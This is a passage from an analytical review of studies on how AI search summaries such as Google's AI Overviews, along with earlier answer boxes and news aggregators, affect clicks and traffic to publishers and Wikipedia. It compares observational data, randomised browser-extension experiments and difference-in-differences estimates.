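A few extra lines of excerpt cut clicks by almost a quarter. Dellarocas and colleagues had expected longer excerpts to increase clicks at first, by showing readers what an article was about, and to reduce them only once they gave too much away. They found no such increase, possibly because readers could already tell from the headline whether they were interested. Clicks did not differ significantly between the two longest versions, so some readers seem to want the full article however much of the opening they have seen. Readers were also more likely to click on technology, entertainment and sport than on local, international or business news. Dellarocas and colleagues suggest that, for the latter three topics,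 many people want to know that something happened but don't need the details.

When several articles on the same story appeared together, readers were more likely to click the one with the longer excerpt. This fits Jeon's point about how newspapers compete over excerpt length.

Random assignment makes this experiment better evidence of cause and effect than any of the closures, but it tests a narrower question. Everyone in it was already using the app and had already picked a story. The falling percentages measure the effect per display, so they cannot show whether newspapers would have had more visits without Newscron.

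### Why a list of links may not predict an answer

Most of these studies find that aggregators complemented publishers on average, probably because they showed readers stories they would have missed but included so little of each that readers had to click through to read it. Aggregators replaced publishers where they offered the same thing. Large Spanish publishers lost home-page views to aggregators' own pages of headlines, and Newscron's longer excerpts reduced clicks on the articles they came from.

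The Newscron results suggest that an AI summary should reduce clicks because it can substitute for the article, but not by how much. Newscron's excerpts were the first lines of one article, cut off at a set length. An AI Overview is written to answer a question, so it may satisfy more people than an opening paragraph of the same length. The AP result is evidence against a reduction in clicks, because even full stories on Google's own pages were associated with more reading elsewhere.

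People also use news aggregators and AI answers differently. Readers browsing headlines often don't know what they are looking for, and the Spanish readers lost most in breaking stories and subjects that their usual papers neglected. An AI answer has less to add because the person asking has already chosen the subject, though it can still lead them to an unfamiliar source.

AI summaries also differ from news aggregators in what readers would use without them. When Google News closed in Spain, readers lost a list of links and fell back on home pages and ordinary searches. If Google removed AI Overviews, readers would still have the search results, which link to many publishers. Much of the benefit that the Spanish studies attribute to the aggregator would therefore exist with or without the summary. An estimate of the effect of AI summaries has to compare a results page with an answer and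 links to one with only links.

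## Comparing search pages with and without an answer on them

The simplest way to compare search pages with and without an answer is to record what people do on real results pages, sort the pages by whether they had an answer, and count the clicks in each group. Researchers used this method long before AI Overviews existed. Its weakness is that search engines don't show answers on a random set of searches.

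### Answer boxes before generative AI

By 2010, Microsoft's Bing was putting weather forecasts, definitions and flight times at the top of its search results. In *Addressing People's Information Needs Directly in a Web Search Result Page*, Chilton and Teevan (2011) compared 15 kinds of answer using one week of Bing's logs, covering more than 200 million queries from 8 million users. When Bing showed a dictionary definition, people clicked an ordinary search result 30% as often as the average for all 15 kinds, and they seldom clicked on the definition either. The pattern was similar but weaker for currency conversions. Chilton and Teevan concluded that these answers were taking clicks from the results below them.

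Other answers fit that account less well. The time-zone answer gave the local time in full and had no links, yet people clicked the results beneath it 1.32 times as often as average. The study also compared kinds of answer only with one another, not with pages that had no answer, so it can't rule out that people who look up a word click very little whatever Bing shows them.

McMahon, Johnson and Hecht (2017), in *The Substantial Interdependence of Wikipedia and Google*, avoided this problem by changing the search page. They recruited 224 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to install a browser extension and look up seven things each on Google. For a randomly chosen group, the extension silently removed knowledge panels and direct answers that might have come from Wikipedia, but left Wikipedia's ordinary link in place. In the main comparison, people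 went on to Wikipedia after 20.5% of searches without the panels and answers and 11.1% of searches with them, so the panels and answers cut visits to Wikipedia by almost half.

The result comes from only 438 searches, all on topics the researchers had set, such as films and celebrities. In a companion trial, 22 people searched as they normally would for two to three weeks, and the difference was in the same direction but inconclusive. The panels also made participants more likely to credit Google for the information. When asked where they had found it, 52% named Google when the panels were present, compared with 9% when they were not.

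### Why a plain comparison can mislead

*Google the Gatekeeper* (Gleason, Hu and colleagues, 2023) did not alter the search pages but collected enough data to check how misleading a simple comparison of them is. In 2020, 1,756 people ran a browser extension that saved each Google results page as they saw it, and the analysis covered 477,485 pages. People were 37 percentage points less likely to click when the top result was a direct answer, such as a definition or a sports score, than when it was an ordinary link.

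Some of that difference comes from *selection*, because Google tends to show answers on searches that would have drawn few clicks anyway. Suppose people make 100 searches for quick facts and click a result on 10% of them, and 100 searches for something to read and click a result on 40%. Google shows an answer on 80 of the quick-fact searches and 20 of the others, and the answers don't affect whether anyone clicks. People then click a result on 16% of the searches with an answer and 34% of those without one. A researcher who compared the two groups would wrongly conclude that answers cut clicks by about half.

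To reduce this bias, Gleason and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of queries with nearly the same meaning, only one of which had triggered the answer. They also adjusted for the topics and other features on the page, and for whether the person had clicked on the previous results page.

| Feature | Plain difference in click rate | After matching and adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | −37 points | −12.1 points |
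| Knowledge panel | −12 points | No clear effect |
| Featured snippet | −10 points | −6.5 points |

Matching removed two-thirds of the difference for direct answers, but not all of what it removed was necessarily bias. Only 345 pairs of direct-answer queries were similar enough to keep. A query that always triggers an answer, as a currency conversion might, has no match and drops out, and answers may replace the most visits on those queries. The 12.1-point estimate could therefore be too low for direct answers in general. Matched queries may also differ in ways that nobody measured. Gleason and colleagues calculated that these differences would have to matter more than any group of factors they had measured to explain away the effects on clicks.

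The two studies measured different things, which could explain why the result for knowledge panels seems to contradict the Wikipedia experiment. McMahon and colleagues removed direct answers along with the panels and counted only visits to Wikipedia. Gleason and colleagues counted clicks on any link. A panel that led readers to skip Wikipedia and open another site would reduce visits to Wikipedia without changing the total number of clicks.

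### Pew's study of AI Overviews

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) makes a simple comparison between Google results pages with and without AI Overviews. Pew, an American research organisation, obtained the browsing records of 900 US adults for March 2025. These adults visited Google results pages 91,121 times, using 68,879 distinct queries, and about 18% of searches produced an Overview. Pew then looked at what each person did next.

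| Next action | Pages with an Overview | Pages without |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source cited in the Overview | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

After most of the other visits, people either searched again or went to a site not listed on the page. Pew counted a session as ended if the person left the browser for five seconds or more, so the bottom row includes satisfied readers, people who gave up and people who had only switched to another app.

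*The Unknown Effect of Google A.I. Overviews on Search Traffic*, an article on the blog Pixel Envy, describes Pew's result as a 47% drop, from 15% to 8%. For sources as a group, clicks on cited pages also count. Including them, people clicked through on about 9% of visits with an Overview, which is 40% lower than the 15% without one.

Overviews appeared more often on longer searches and on questions. Pew found them on 8% of searches with one or two words, 53% of those with ten or more, and 60% of those that began with a question word. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, which sets out Pew's methods, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tested whether such differences explained the result. They used a regression, a statistical model, to estimate how clicking varied with the presence of an Overview while holding constant the number of words in the query, whether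 it began with a question word, whether it contained both a noun and a verb, and how readily each person clicked in general.

With these controls, the odds of a click (clicks divided by non-clicks) were still about half as high when a short, simple query produced an Overview. The raw percentages give nearly the same ratio, so the controls made little difference. The ratio rose by about 2% for each extra word in the query, so the reduction was smaller for longer queries.

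However, the controls describe the form of a query, not what the person wanted. "How old is Tom Hanks" and "How do mortgage brokers work" are both five-word questions with a noun and a verb, so the controls don't distinguish them, although far more people would want to read a page about the second. The regression also includes searches for a particular website, such as "facebook". People nearly always click a result after these searches, and an Overview would add little to them. Gleason and colleagues removed such searches from their data. Keeping them probably makes the difference Pew found too large.

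Selection could also bias the comparison in the opposite direction. If Google shows Overviews mostly on complicated questions that used to send people to several pages, those searches would have drawn more clicks than average without an Overview, and the comparison would understate the loss of clicks. Chapekis and colleagues accordingly say that their data cannot support causal claims. The 40% is close to the 39.8% that Agarwal and Sen estimated by hiding Overviews at random. This is some evidence that selection did not produce most of the difference, though the two studies counted clicks differently.

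### March searches and April pages

Pew's records listed the addresses people had visited but not what was on the results pages. To learn which searches had produced an Overview, Pew had a scraping service repeat them in April. The 2025 report dates this to April 7–17, and the later paper to April 10–11. Google may have shown an Overview in April on a search that had none in March, or the reverse. Search Engine Journal's *Validity Of Pew Research On Google AI Search Results Challenged* objects that Overviews also differ between browsers, and reports that the same query gave entirely different links in two of them.

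If these errors were random, they would mix some pages from each group into the other and make the groups look more alike, so the true difference would be larger than Pew's estimate. Errors that weren't random could instead make Pew's estimate too large. For example, Google might have withdrawn Overviews after March from searches where people kept clicking past them.

Because of the delay, if someone opened a link in March that had left the first page by April, Pew would also have recorded the person as leaving Google for an unrelated site. Pew collected at most three cited sources per Overview, so it would have missed clicks on any others. The 1% figure for cited sources is therefore probably too low. Missed clicks may also partly explain why Pew's click rates are so far below the 52.5% in Gleason and colleagues' data, although that study also left out searches that people immediately followed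 with another search. The ratio between Pew's two groups is more trustworthy than either rate if Pew missed a similar share of clicks in both.

Search Engine Journal also quotes Duane Forrester, formerly of Bing, who argued that 66,000 queries are too few because Google handles almost 500 billion a month. This objection is weak because the precision of an estimate depends on how many people and searches are sampled, and hardly at all on what fraction of the total they make up. In the regression, the difference in clicking is about 13 times its standard error, a measure of how far chance alone would typically move it.

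A better objection, from Pixel Envy, is that Pew did not separate Overviews from older features such as featured snippets. Some pages in the group without an Overview would have had another kind of answer, and some Overviews appeared alongside a snippet. Pew therefore compared pages with an Overview with a mixture of other pages, not with plain lists of links.

Google told Search Engine Journal that the study used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset" and that it had seen no significant drop in total traffic to the web. It did not say what was wrong with the queries. Pixel Envy's *That Pew Report Is Sure Looking Like a Foundational Text, Unfortunately* quotes a BBC article in which Pew's Aaron Smith replied that web analytics firms had reached broadly similar results. One of these firms is Ahrefs, which sells search optimisation software. PPC Land's *Google executive defends AI search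 features amid publisher traffic concerns* reports that Ahrefs compared 150,000 search terms that triggered Overviews with 150,000 other informational terms and estimated that Overviews reduced clicks on the top-ranked page by 34.5%. Ahrefs used click data from before and after Overviews launched, which helps account for selection because a term that never drew many clicks would have had a low rate in both periods. But the estimate covers only the top result, and some of its lost clicks may have gone to other pages.

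### Publishers' traffic and Google's reply

Publishers also point to their own traffic. The most widely cited figures come from Chartbeat, whose software counts page views on thousands of publishers' sites. *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that visits from Google Search fell by a third in the year to November 2025. *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that these visits fell by 40% between July 2025 and July 2026, twice the rate of the year before. If the figures cover comparable sites, publishers were getting roughly half as many visits from Google Search in July 2026 as two years earlier.

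The starting month can make a large difference. Tobitt also gives a fall of only 21% since May 2023. If both of Tobitt's figures cover the same sites and end in the same month, search referrals rose by about 18% between May 2023 and November 2024, when the US held a presidential election. A chart in *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) shows that total US traffic to top news sites also peaked in November 2024, at about 68 million visits. It had fallen to 47.6 million by August 2026. Declines measured from November 2024 therefore include the end of the election, but the 40% fall does not, because it starts in July 2025.

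Traffic figures also depend on what counts as search. Search Engine Land's *Google traffic to news publishers is steady, but it isn't traditional Search* reports Chartbeat data in which search supplied 19% of traffic to 565 US and British news publishers, little changed since early 2019. That figure includes Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles on phones, which had come to send publishers more readers than Google's ordinary results did.

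Judging by Chartbeat's other figures, the cause probably has something to do with search. Search Engine Land reports that page views from Google Search fell by 34% year over year, while publishers' total page views fell by just 6%. If people had simply lost interest in the news, direct visits should have dropped sharply too, but they grew. Besides AI Overviews, possible causes include changes to Google's rankings and people asking chatbots instead. Direct visits are also an imperfect comparison, because some readers who stop arriving through Google may type in the publisher's address.

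In the August 2025 post, Reid complained that reports of dramatic declines often relied on flawed methods, isolated examples or losses from before Google launched its AI features. The point about timing is fair in some cases. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* lists a 55% fall in *Business Insider*'s search traffic between April 2022 and April 2025 as an effect of zero-click searching, but AI Overviews became standard in the US only in the last of those three years. The complaint about isolated examples doesn't apply to Chartbeat, which covers thousands of sites.

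Google's statement that total clicks are stable could be true even if publishers' figures are right. Pew Research Center found that only 5% of ordinary search results linked to news sites. If news sites also received 5% of clicks, a 40% drop in their clicks would lower Google's total by 2%. Similarweb's estimate that worldwide search traffic had fallen by 15% in a year, which CJR reported in July 2025, is harder to reconcile with Google's statement. Google has not published the numbers that would settle the disagreement. Testing its further claim, that the remaining clicks are more valuable, would require tracking what visitors do after they click.

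CJR also cites Similarweb's finding that the share of news searches without a click rose from 56% to nearly 69% in the year after AI Overviews launched. Extra searches alone could explain this only if the number of news searches had grown by about 42% and none of the added searches had ended in a click.

A comparison group can change the result a great deal. When Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan compared English Wikipedia articles with German ones, a fall of nearly 16% shrank to an estimated effect of about 5%. Google disputes even that estimate because it considers referrals the wrong measure, according to *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026).

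No such comparison is available for Chartbeat's publishers as a whole. Their figures show that they have lost a large share of their search visits, and that neither extra searching nor chatbots have made up for the loss on their sites. *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (Axios, 2026) reports that referrals from ChatGPT more than tripled between December 2024 and December 2025, but chatbots still supplied less than 1% of page views. The figures don't show how much each cause contributed to the 40% fall in search traffic. The effect of AI summaries could even be larger than the whole fall, since search traffic might have grown without them.

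## Randomised experiments that hide AI summaries

Agarwal and Sen, of the Indian School of Business and Carnegie Mellon University, used a browser extension to hide AI Overviews from a random set of people, as McMahon and colleagues had done with knowledge panels. Google could do the same from its own servers. Agarwal and Sen posted a draft of their paper, *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026), in April 2026 and a revision in June. The revision's main results differ slightly from the draft's.

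### Recruiting people and hiding the summaries

Agarwal and Sen recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. PPC Land reports that 3,710 people began the screening survey and 1,065 ended up in the study. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, and to use their computer for more than paid surveys. The extension then checked the previous 20 days of their browsing history and excluded anyone with fewer than ten visits to Google, 25 different sites or ten days of activity. Agarwal and Sen also excluded 19 people who worked as search-quality raters for Google, because they search differently from ordinary people.

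A computer randomly assigned participants to three groups. The 396 people in the control group saw Google as usual. For another 374, the extension removed any Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode whenever they searched. Participants earned a bonus if they kept the extension for two weeks. Afterwards, more than 95% of people in the first two groups said they had noticed no change to their search pages or weren't sure, so those without Overviews were probably not clicking more to please the researchers.

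Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, registered their plan the day before recruitment began. It listed the outcomes and subgroups they would examine, which limited their freedom to pick favourable results later. They recruited fewer than the 1,500 people they had planned for, but had calculated that about 125 per group would be enough to detect a five-percentage-point change in clicks. The shortfall therefore matters more for the subgroups than for the main result.

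### Clicks with and without an Overview

In the revised paper, Overviews reduced organic clicks by 39.8% on the searches where they appeared, and increased zero-click searches by 34.5%. Organic clicks include clicks on links inside the Overview, so the 39.8% drop already accounts for the visits that Overviews send to the sites they cite.

The April draft covers 70,132 searches in the two main groups, about 42% of which triggered an Overview. When the extension hid an Overview, it still recorded that the search had triggered one, so Agarwal and Sen could compare the same kinds of search in both groups.

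| Searches (April draft) | Clicks per search, Overviews shown | Clicks per search, Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Overview triggered | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| – at the top of the page | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| – lower down | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| No Overview triggered | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The last row is a check on the experiment. On these searches the extension had no AI summary to hide, so both groups saw ordinary Google pages and should have clicked about equally often. If the extension had changed people's behaviour in some other way, or if one group happened to include more people who click often, the groups would probably have differed here too. The gap of 0.03 is small enough to be due to chance. Even if it were real, correcting for it in proportion would lower the estimated effect only from 38% to about 35%.

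The table also shows that a study with only the control group would have found 40% fewer clicks on searches with an Overview (0.38 per search) than on searches without one (0.63), very close to the causal estimate of 38%. The two estimates are close because the searches Google chose for Overviews were not unusual in how many clicks they drew. When the extension hid the Overviews, people clicked 0.61 times per search on those searches and 0.66 times on the rest.

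The agreement doesn't make simple comparisons reliable in general, as Gleason and colleagues' results for direct answers showed. It could also disappear if Google starts showing Overviews on other kinds of search.

More than 80% of Overviews were at the top of the page, and these accounted for almost the whole effect. They reduced clicks by 47%, and clicks on the first ordinary result fell from 0.23 to 0.12 per search. Overviews lower down made no measurable difference. Moving an Overview down the page might not give publishers their clicks back, though, because Google decides where each one goes, and it may put them lower on searches where people already know which site they want and would ignore a summary anywhere.

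*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) randomly varied the position of AI summaries on the page, but it measured opinions rather than site visits. Among people who trusted AI more, summaries that described benefits were somewhat more persuasive at the top of the page than in the middle, though the evidence was weak. For summaries that described harms, position made no clear difference.

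The June revision separates searches by purpose. About 71% were informational, 18% were *navigational* (looking for a particular site) and 12% were *transactional* (looking to buy or do something). According to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren’t Lower Quality*, Overviews appeared on 53% of informational searches, 15% of navigational ones and 6% of transactional ones. Hiding them added 0.26 clicks per informational search. It had no clear effect on the other two kinds, but so few of those searches had an Overview that the study could easily have missed an effect.

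After the first two weeks, about 60% of participants kept the extension, and Agarwal and Sen swapped the two main groups. People who lost their Overviews began to click more, and people who got them back clicked less. Those who stayed may not be typical, but the swap compares each person with their own earlier behaviour, so personality differences between the groups can't explain the result.

### Whether people searched more

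Agarwal and Sen tested Google's claim that Overviews make people search more, using data from the 713 people in the two main groups who stayed for the full two weeks. Those with Overviews made 98 searches each on average, about five more than those without. That difference could easily be due to chance, and they conclude that Overviews did not change how much people searched. But the data are also compatible with Overviews having raised the number of searches by nearly a quarter or lowered it by an eighth.

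Total clicks per person are a better measure, because they include clicks from any extra searches. On searches that triggered an Overview, people who saw the Overviews made 16 clicks each over the two weeks, and people who didn't made 23.5. That is a loss of 32% instead of 38%. If Overviews prompted extra searches, those searches recovered only a small part of the lost clicks.

Search companies can measure changes in use far more precisely. *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025) describes a test on 1% of traffic at Baidu, the Chinese search engine, which compared a new AI search system with the old one. Daily users rose by 1.85% and page views by 1.04%. This supports the idea that AI makes people search more, but increases this small would make up for very little of a 40% loss of clicks on the affected searches. The test's four measures all concern use of Baidu itself, so they don't show what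 happened to visits to other sites.

Searching rose much more in a *Washington Post* experiment that *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* analyses. In October and early November 2024, the newspaper added AI answers with links to up to five of its articles to its site's search page for 10,922 readers. Another 26,639 readers got only the ordinary results. Readers with AI answers opened 18.9% fewer articles per search but searched 29.4% more often, so they opened 4.9% more articles each in total.

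Part of the contrast with Google may come from the links. About 31% of the articles that these readers opened straight after a search were cited in the answer, although some readers may have reached them through the ordinary results underneath. In Agarwal and Sen's data, links inside Overviews supplied about 8% of all clicks. The *Post*'s readers had also come to the site to read news. About 21% of searches ended the visit with or without an AI answer, so the answers don't seem to have satisfied readers enough to make them leave.

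The share of searches that led directly to another search rose from 10% to 22%. Some of these readers may have become curious, and others may have found the answer inadequate. The *Post* didn't disclose exactly how it assigned readers, and the share who got AI answers varied from day to day. The researchers therefore compared readers who had first searched on the same day, but this gives less assurance that the groups were comparable than if the researchers had randomly assigned readers themselves.

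The two experiments also differ in what people were used to. The *Post* gave readers something new, while Agarwal and Sen took away a feature that Americans had used for more than a year. If Overviews have gradually led people to bring more questions to Google, hiding them for two weeks would not necessarily undo that habit.

### Advertisements and satisfaction

Overviews had no measurable effect on clicks on sponsored links, which averaged about 0.02 per search in both groups. Agarwal and Sen warn that they could have missed a small change, but a large one should have been visible. PPC Land cites a study of 42 organisations by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, in which click-through rates for advertisements fell by 68% between June 2024 and September 2025 on searches with Overviews. If Overviews had caused that whole fall, hiding them should have roughly tripled the clicks on sponsored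 links.

At the end of the two weeks, participants rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and how easy it was to find. People with and without Overviews gave almost identical ratings, averaging about 4 out of 5. Agarwal and Sen conclude that Overviews take traffic from publishers without measurably improving search for users.

The click data seem to suggest the opposite, because people who stop clicking when they see an Overview have presumably found something useful in it. In an interview with Eric Seufert, *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Agarwal suggested that people read whatever is at the top of the page and are just as happy to open a link when there is no summary. Agarwal also acknowledged that people might not remember two weeks later that searching had been slightly more convenient. The questions could detect a large change,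 since people sent to AI Mode gave much lower ratings. But the result doesn't rule out that Overviews save a few seconds on each search, and the ratings don't measure whether people got correct answers.

*AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Rolon-Merette and colleagues that found a similar puzzle. Participants thought Overviews were useful, but Overviews did not reduce the mental effort of searching.

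### Whether the lost visits were worth having

If Reid is right that Overviews mostly remove "bounce" clicks, the remaining visits should be better on average than visits made without Overviews. Agarwal and Sen added a test of this to the June revision. For searches that triggered an Overview, they compared what people in each group did after clicking.

Search Engine Journal reports that the groups did not differ significantly on any of the three measures. About four in ten clicks that opened in the same tab led back to the results page. Around 18% of visits ended within ten seconds without further action. Time on site was also similar, although this is hard to measure accurately.

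In the revision, people clicked 0.62 times per search with Overviews hidden and 0.37 times with them shown, so Overviews removed 0.25 clicks per search. With Overviews hidden, only about 0.11 clicks per search (18% of 0.62) led to a visit of under ten seconds. Even if Overviews had eliminated all of those, more than half of the lost clicks would have led to longer visits. The share of very short visits was the same in both groups, so the lost visits were probably about as likely to be short as the remaining ones.

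A reader who takes one fact from a page may need longer than ten seconds to find it, so the ten-second measure alone would miss some of the visits Reid describes. But if Overviews mostly removed visits by people who take a fact and leave, people who saw Overviews should also have returned to the results page less often and spent longer on the site on average.

The study could not track whether people went on to buy something or subscribe. It also recorded too few clicks on links inside Overviews to judge the quality of those clicks separately. Sen told Seufert that Google might be measuring something else or using a much larger sample, but that any explanation would still have to account for the lack of a difference in what people did immediately after clicking. Agarwal assumes Google has run the same kind of experiment on millions of users, but Sen had seen no data from Google that would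 settle the question.

### Why the AI Mode results are only exploratory

People sent to AI Mode clicked 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.53 across all searches in the control group. Agarwal and Sen counted a whole conversation as one search, however many questions it contained, so clicks per question were probably even lower.

But many people left this group. Some uninstalled the extension, and others added a different one that forces Google to show a plain page of links. Random assignment can't keep groups alike if one loses many more people than the other. Those who stayed may have been people who like AI answers and click less than average whatever they see, which would explain part of the difference in clicks.

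Even the people who stayed rated their satisfaction and the quality of the information more than a point lower than the control group did on the five-point scale, and the people who had left were probably unhappier. The extension also forced every search into AI Mode, including searches for the name of a website. People who choose AI Mode can save it for questions that suit it, so they could click differently and have a different opinion of it.

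### How far the results apply

All the searches took place in Chrome on desktop computers in the United States. On a phone, an Overview fills more of the screen and pushes the links further down, so the effect there may be larger. The participants also take part in research for money and use the web a lot.

Agarwal and Sen found differences between users that could bias the result in either direction. Overviews reduced clicks per search by about 0.32 among people over 37 and 0.18 among younger people. The reduction was 0.28 among people comfortable with AI tools and 0.15 among the rest. The participants were young for American adults, with an average age of 38, which would make the overall estimate too low. If paid online volunteers are also unusually comfortable with AI, that would make the estimate too high. Both differences only just reached statistical significance, and Agarwal and Sen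 tested five characteristics, so either could be due to chance.

Google complained that Pew's searches were not typical, and the same could be true of these searches. That would limit how widely the 39.8% figure applies, but it would not undermine the comparison between the randomly assigned groups.

The estimate also describes Google as it was in January and February 2026. Sen told Seufert that people might learn to scroll past Overviews, which would weaken the effect, or that Google might move towards something like AI Mode, which would strengthen it. Google has since tried to make the links in Overviews more prominent, and it may be showing Overviews on more kinds of search. In a late September 2026 check described by Search Engine Journal, Overviews appeared for 93 of 100 large companies' names, whereas in the experiment they appeared on only 15% of navigational searches. People who type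 a company's name usually want its website and may click through anyway. If so, the average effect per display could fall even as the total number of lost visits rises.

A larger difficulty is that only 374 people lost their Overviews, so publishers had no reason to change what they wrote and Google had no reason to redesign its results page. If Google had to remove Overviews for everyone, it might show more featured snippets in their place, and Gleason and colleagues found that those reduce clicks too. Publishers would then recover fewer visits than the experiment suggests. In the longer run, though, publishers who expected more traffic might produce more pages worth visiting, which would increase visits.

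The 39.8% is the effect each time an Overview is displayed, averaged over every site that people might have opened. It is much larger than Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's estimate of about 5% for Wikipedia, partly because theirs covers all of Wikipedia's search visits, including many from searches that showed no Overview. Some kinds of site may also lose far more than others, but Agarwal and Sen had too few participants to estimate the loss for particular groups of publishers, such as those that have licensing deals with Google.

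## Comparing sites before and after AI summaries were introduced

Researchers have compared activity on Wikipedia and Reddit before and after Google launched AI Overviews to estimate the effects on particular sites, which Agarwal and Sen's experiment doesn't measure. English Wikipedia seems to have lost about 5% of its visits from search, while comments rose by 12% in the Reddit communities that Overviews can cite.

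Both studies use difference-in-differences, so each result depends on the quality of its comparison group. The timing of a change in visits would not be enough to show that AI summaries caused it. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) finds that search visits to large news publishers held roughly steady until May 2024, when AI Overviews launched in the US, and fell afterwards. But Google also made a broad change to its ranking systems (a core update) in August 2024, and the paper notes that either event could have shifted search visits. Direct visits, which neither event should affect much, fell both before and after May.

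### The Wikipedia regression

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan posted their Wikipedia study in February 2026 and had revised it heavily by October. The October version, which compares monthly search visits to the same articles in different languages, uses this regression:

expected visits = exp(α + δ + β × English × Post)

α has a separate value for each article in each language, so it accounts for lasting differences, such as the English article on photosynthesis always having more readers than the German one. δ has a separate value for each month and accounts for anything that changes visits to both editions by the same percentage, such as a summer drop in readership. *English* is 1 for English articles and 0 for the others, and *Post* is 1 from May 2024 onwards and 0 before. Their product is therefore 1 only for English articles after the launch, and β measures how far visits to those articles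 differ from what the other terms predict.

The terms are exponents, so they multiply visits instead of adding to them. In the comparison with German, β is −0.0561, and exp(−0.0561) is about 0.945, which gives the fall of 5.45%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan average this coefficient with the one for French and estimate the loss at about 100 million visits a month.

With the same articles in both languages every month, this regression gives exactly the same estimate as dividing the overall English change by the overall German change. The many articles make the totals very precise, but all of the articles come from just two editions. The standard error reflects variation between articles and months, so it leaves out most of the risk that something else affected one whole edition after May 2024.

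Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan therefore ran several checks on the parallel-trends assumption. They tested whether the two editions were already drifting apart before May 2024, and estimated the gap between them separately for each month. They also projected any earlier drift past the launch to see how much of the fall it would explain. Finally, they used a method called Honest DiD to estimate how far the editions could have diverged for unrelated reasons before the result disappeared.

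A comparison with Japanese articles did well on all of these checks. It showed no significant drift before the launch, and if the slight drift had continued, it would explain only about one percentage point of the fall. The estimate also stayed below zero in the Honest DiD check, which allowed for unrelated divergence after the launch up to half as large as the largest before it. But the Japanese comparison gives a fall of 16.53%, three times the German figure.

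### Why the estimate changed from 15% to 5%

The February version had reported that Overviews reduced traffic to English Wikipedia by about 15%. Almost everything about the study changed between the two versions.

| | February 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Daily page views from all routes | Monthly visits from search engines |
| Comparison languages | Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese together | German and French, with Japanese in an appendix |
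| Start of exposure | March 22, 2024 (first US tests) | May 2024 (full US launch) |
| End of data | August 14, 2024 | December 2024 (July for Japanese) |
| Main calculation | Subtracts changes in views | Compares percentage changes |

Counting search visits is better than counting page views, which include people who typed in Wikipedia's address or followed a link from another article. The new languages also allow a longer comparison, because Google brought Overviews to India, Indonesia, Japan and Brazil on August 15, 2024, and editions read mainly in those countries were no longer unexposed after that date.

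The change of calculation matters most. In the February data, English articles averaged 1,458 views a day before the tests began and 1,216 afterwards, a loss of 242. Articles in the other four languages fell from about 153 to 133, a loss of roughly 20. Subtracting the smaller loss from the larger leaves about 220 views a day, or 15% of the English articles' original average. But, as in the German comparison, subtraction ignores the fact that English articles had far more views to begin with. Articles in the other languages lost 13.5% of their views. The same percentage loss would have left the English articles with about 1,261 views a day, and their actual average of 1,216 was only about 3.5% lower.

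Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also reported a proportional estimate of 3.5% in the February version, as a robustness check. They preferred subtraction because a publisher's income depends on its number of views, and because taking logarithms can mislead when one group is much larger than the other. Those are good reasons to avoid logarithms, but not to avoid the proportional regression, which doesn't take logarithms of the data and gives a result that is easy to convert into a number of views. Two further checks in February also gave smaller figures. A regression weighted by each article's earlier traffic gave a fall of 8.1%. Measuring the fall from a single reference day, instead of from the average before the tests, gave 58 views a day, or about 4%.

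The choice of articles may have added to the problem. The February sample included only articles that ranked among the 1,000 most viewed in one of the five languages on at least one day between July 2023 and March 21, 2024. Some articles qualify because of one busy day, such as the day a celebrity dies, and would lose readers afterwards even without Overviews. Bursts of interest are also far larger in absolute numbers among English readers than among Hindi readers, so subtracting one decline from the other would attribute much of the English decline to Overviews.

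The February version also reports falls in traffic by topic, from 19.6% for culture to 7.4% for science and technology. This order makes sense if a short summary is enough to answer a question about a film star but not one about thermodynamics. But these percentages compare English articles only with their own earlier traffic, so they include the effects of whatever reduced traffic in the other languages.

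### Choosing between German and Japanese

The Japanese estimate comes from the October version's proportional method, so it can't be explained by subtraction. The table lists it with the other comparisons, using the average traffic in each sample.

| Comparison | Change in English | Change in comparison group | Proportional estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page views, four languages (February) | −16.6% | −13.5% | −3.5% |
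| Search visits, German | −15.7% | −10.8% | −5.45% |
| Search visits, Japanese | −15.2% | +1.5% | −16.53% |

The fall in English readership is nearly the same in every row. The estimates differ because German readership fell over the period and Japanese readership didn't. More data on English Wikipedia cannot show which language better represents how English readership would have changed without Overviews.

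Seasonal changes in readership may be part of the reason. The Japanese comparison sets December to April against May to July. Schools in the US and much of Europe close for the summer during the later period, while Japanese schools stay open until late July, so English articles could lose student readers that Japanese articles keep. The regression removes only seasonal changes that both editions share, and five months of earlier data are too few to estimate each edition's own seasonal pattern. If this is the reason, German and French would be better comparisons. On the other hand, if German readers were turning to ChatGPT in 2024 as quickly as English readers, and Japanese readers were not, the Japanese estimate would include visits lost to ChatGPT and the German estimate would not.

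Tests of earlier trends can't show which language edition is the better comparison, because the German and Japanese editions both moved much like the English one before May 2024 and then diverged. The standard error of the Japanese estimate implies a margin of error of about two percentage points either way, but changing the comparison language changes the estimate by eleven points. The experiments on individual users provide independent evidence about which estimate is more plausible.

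### From 40% per display to 5% of visits

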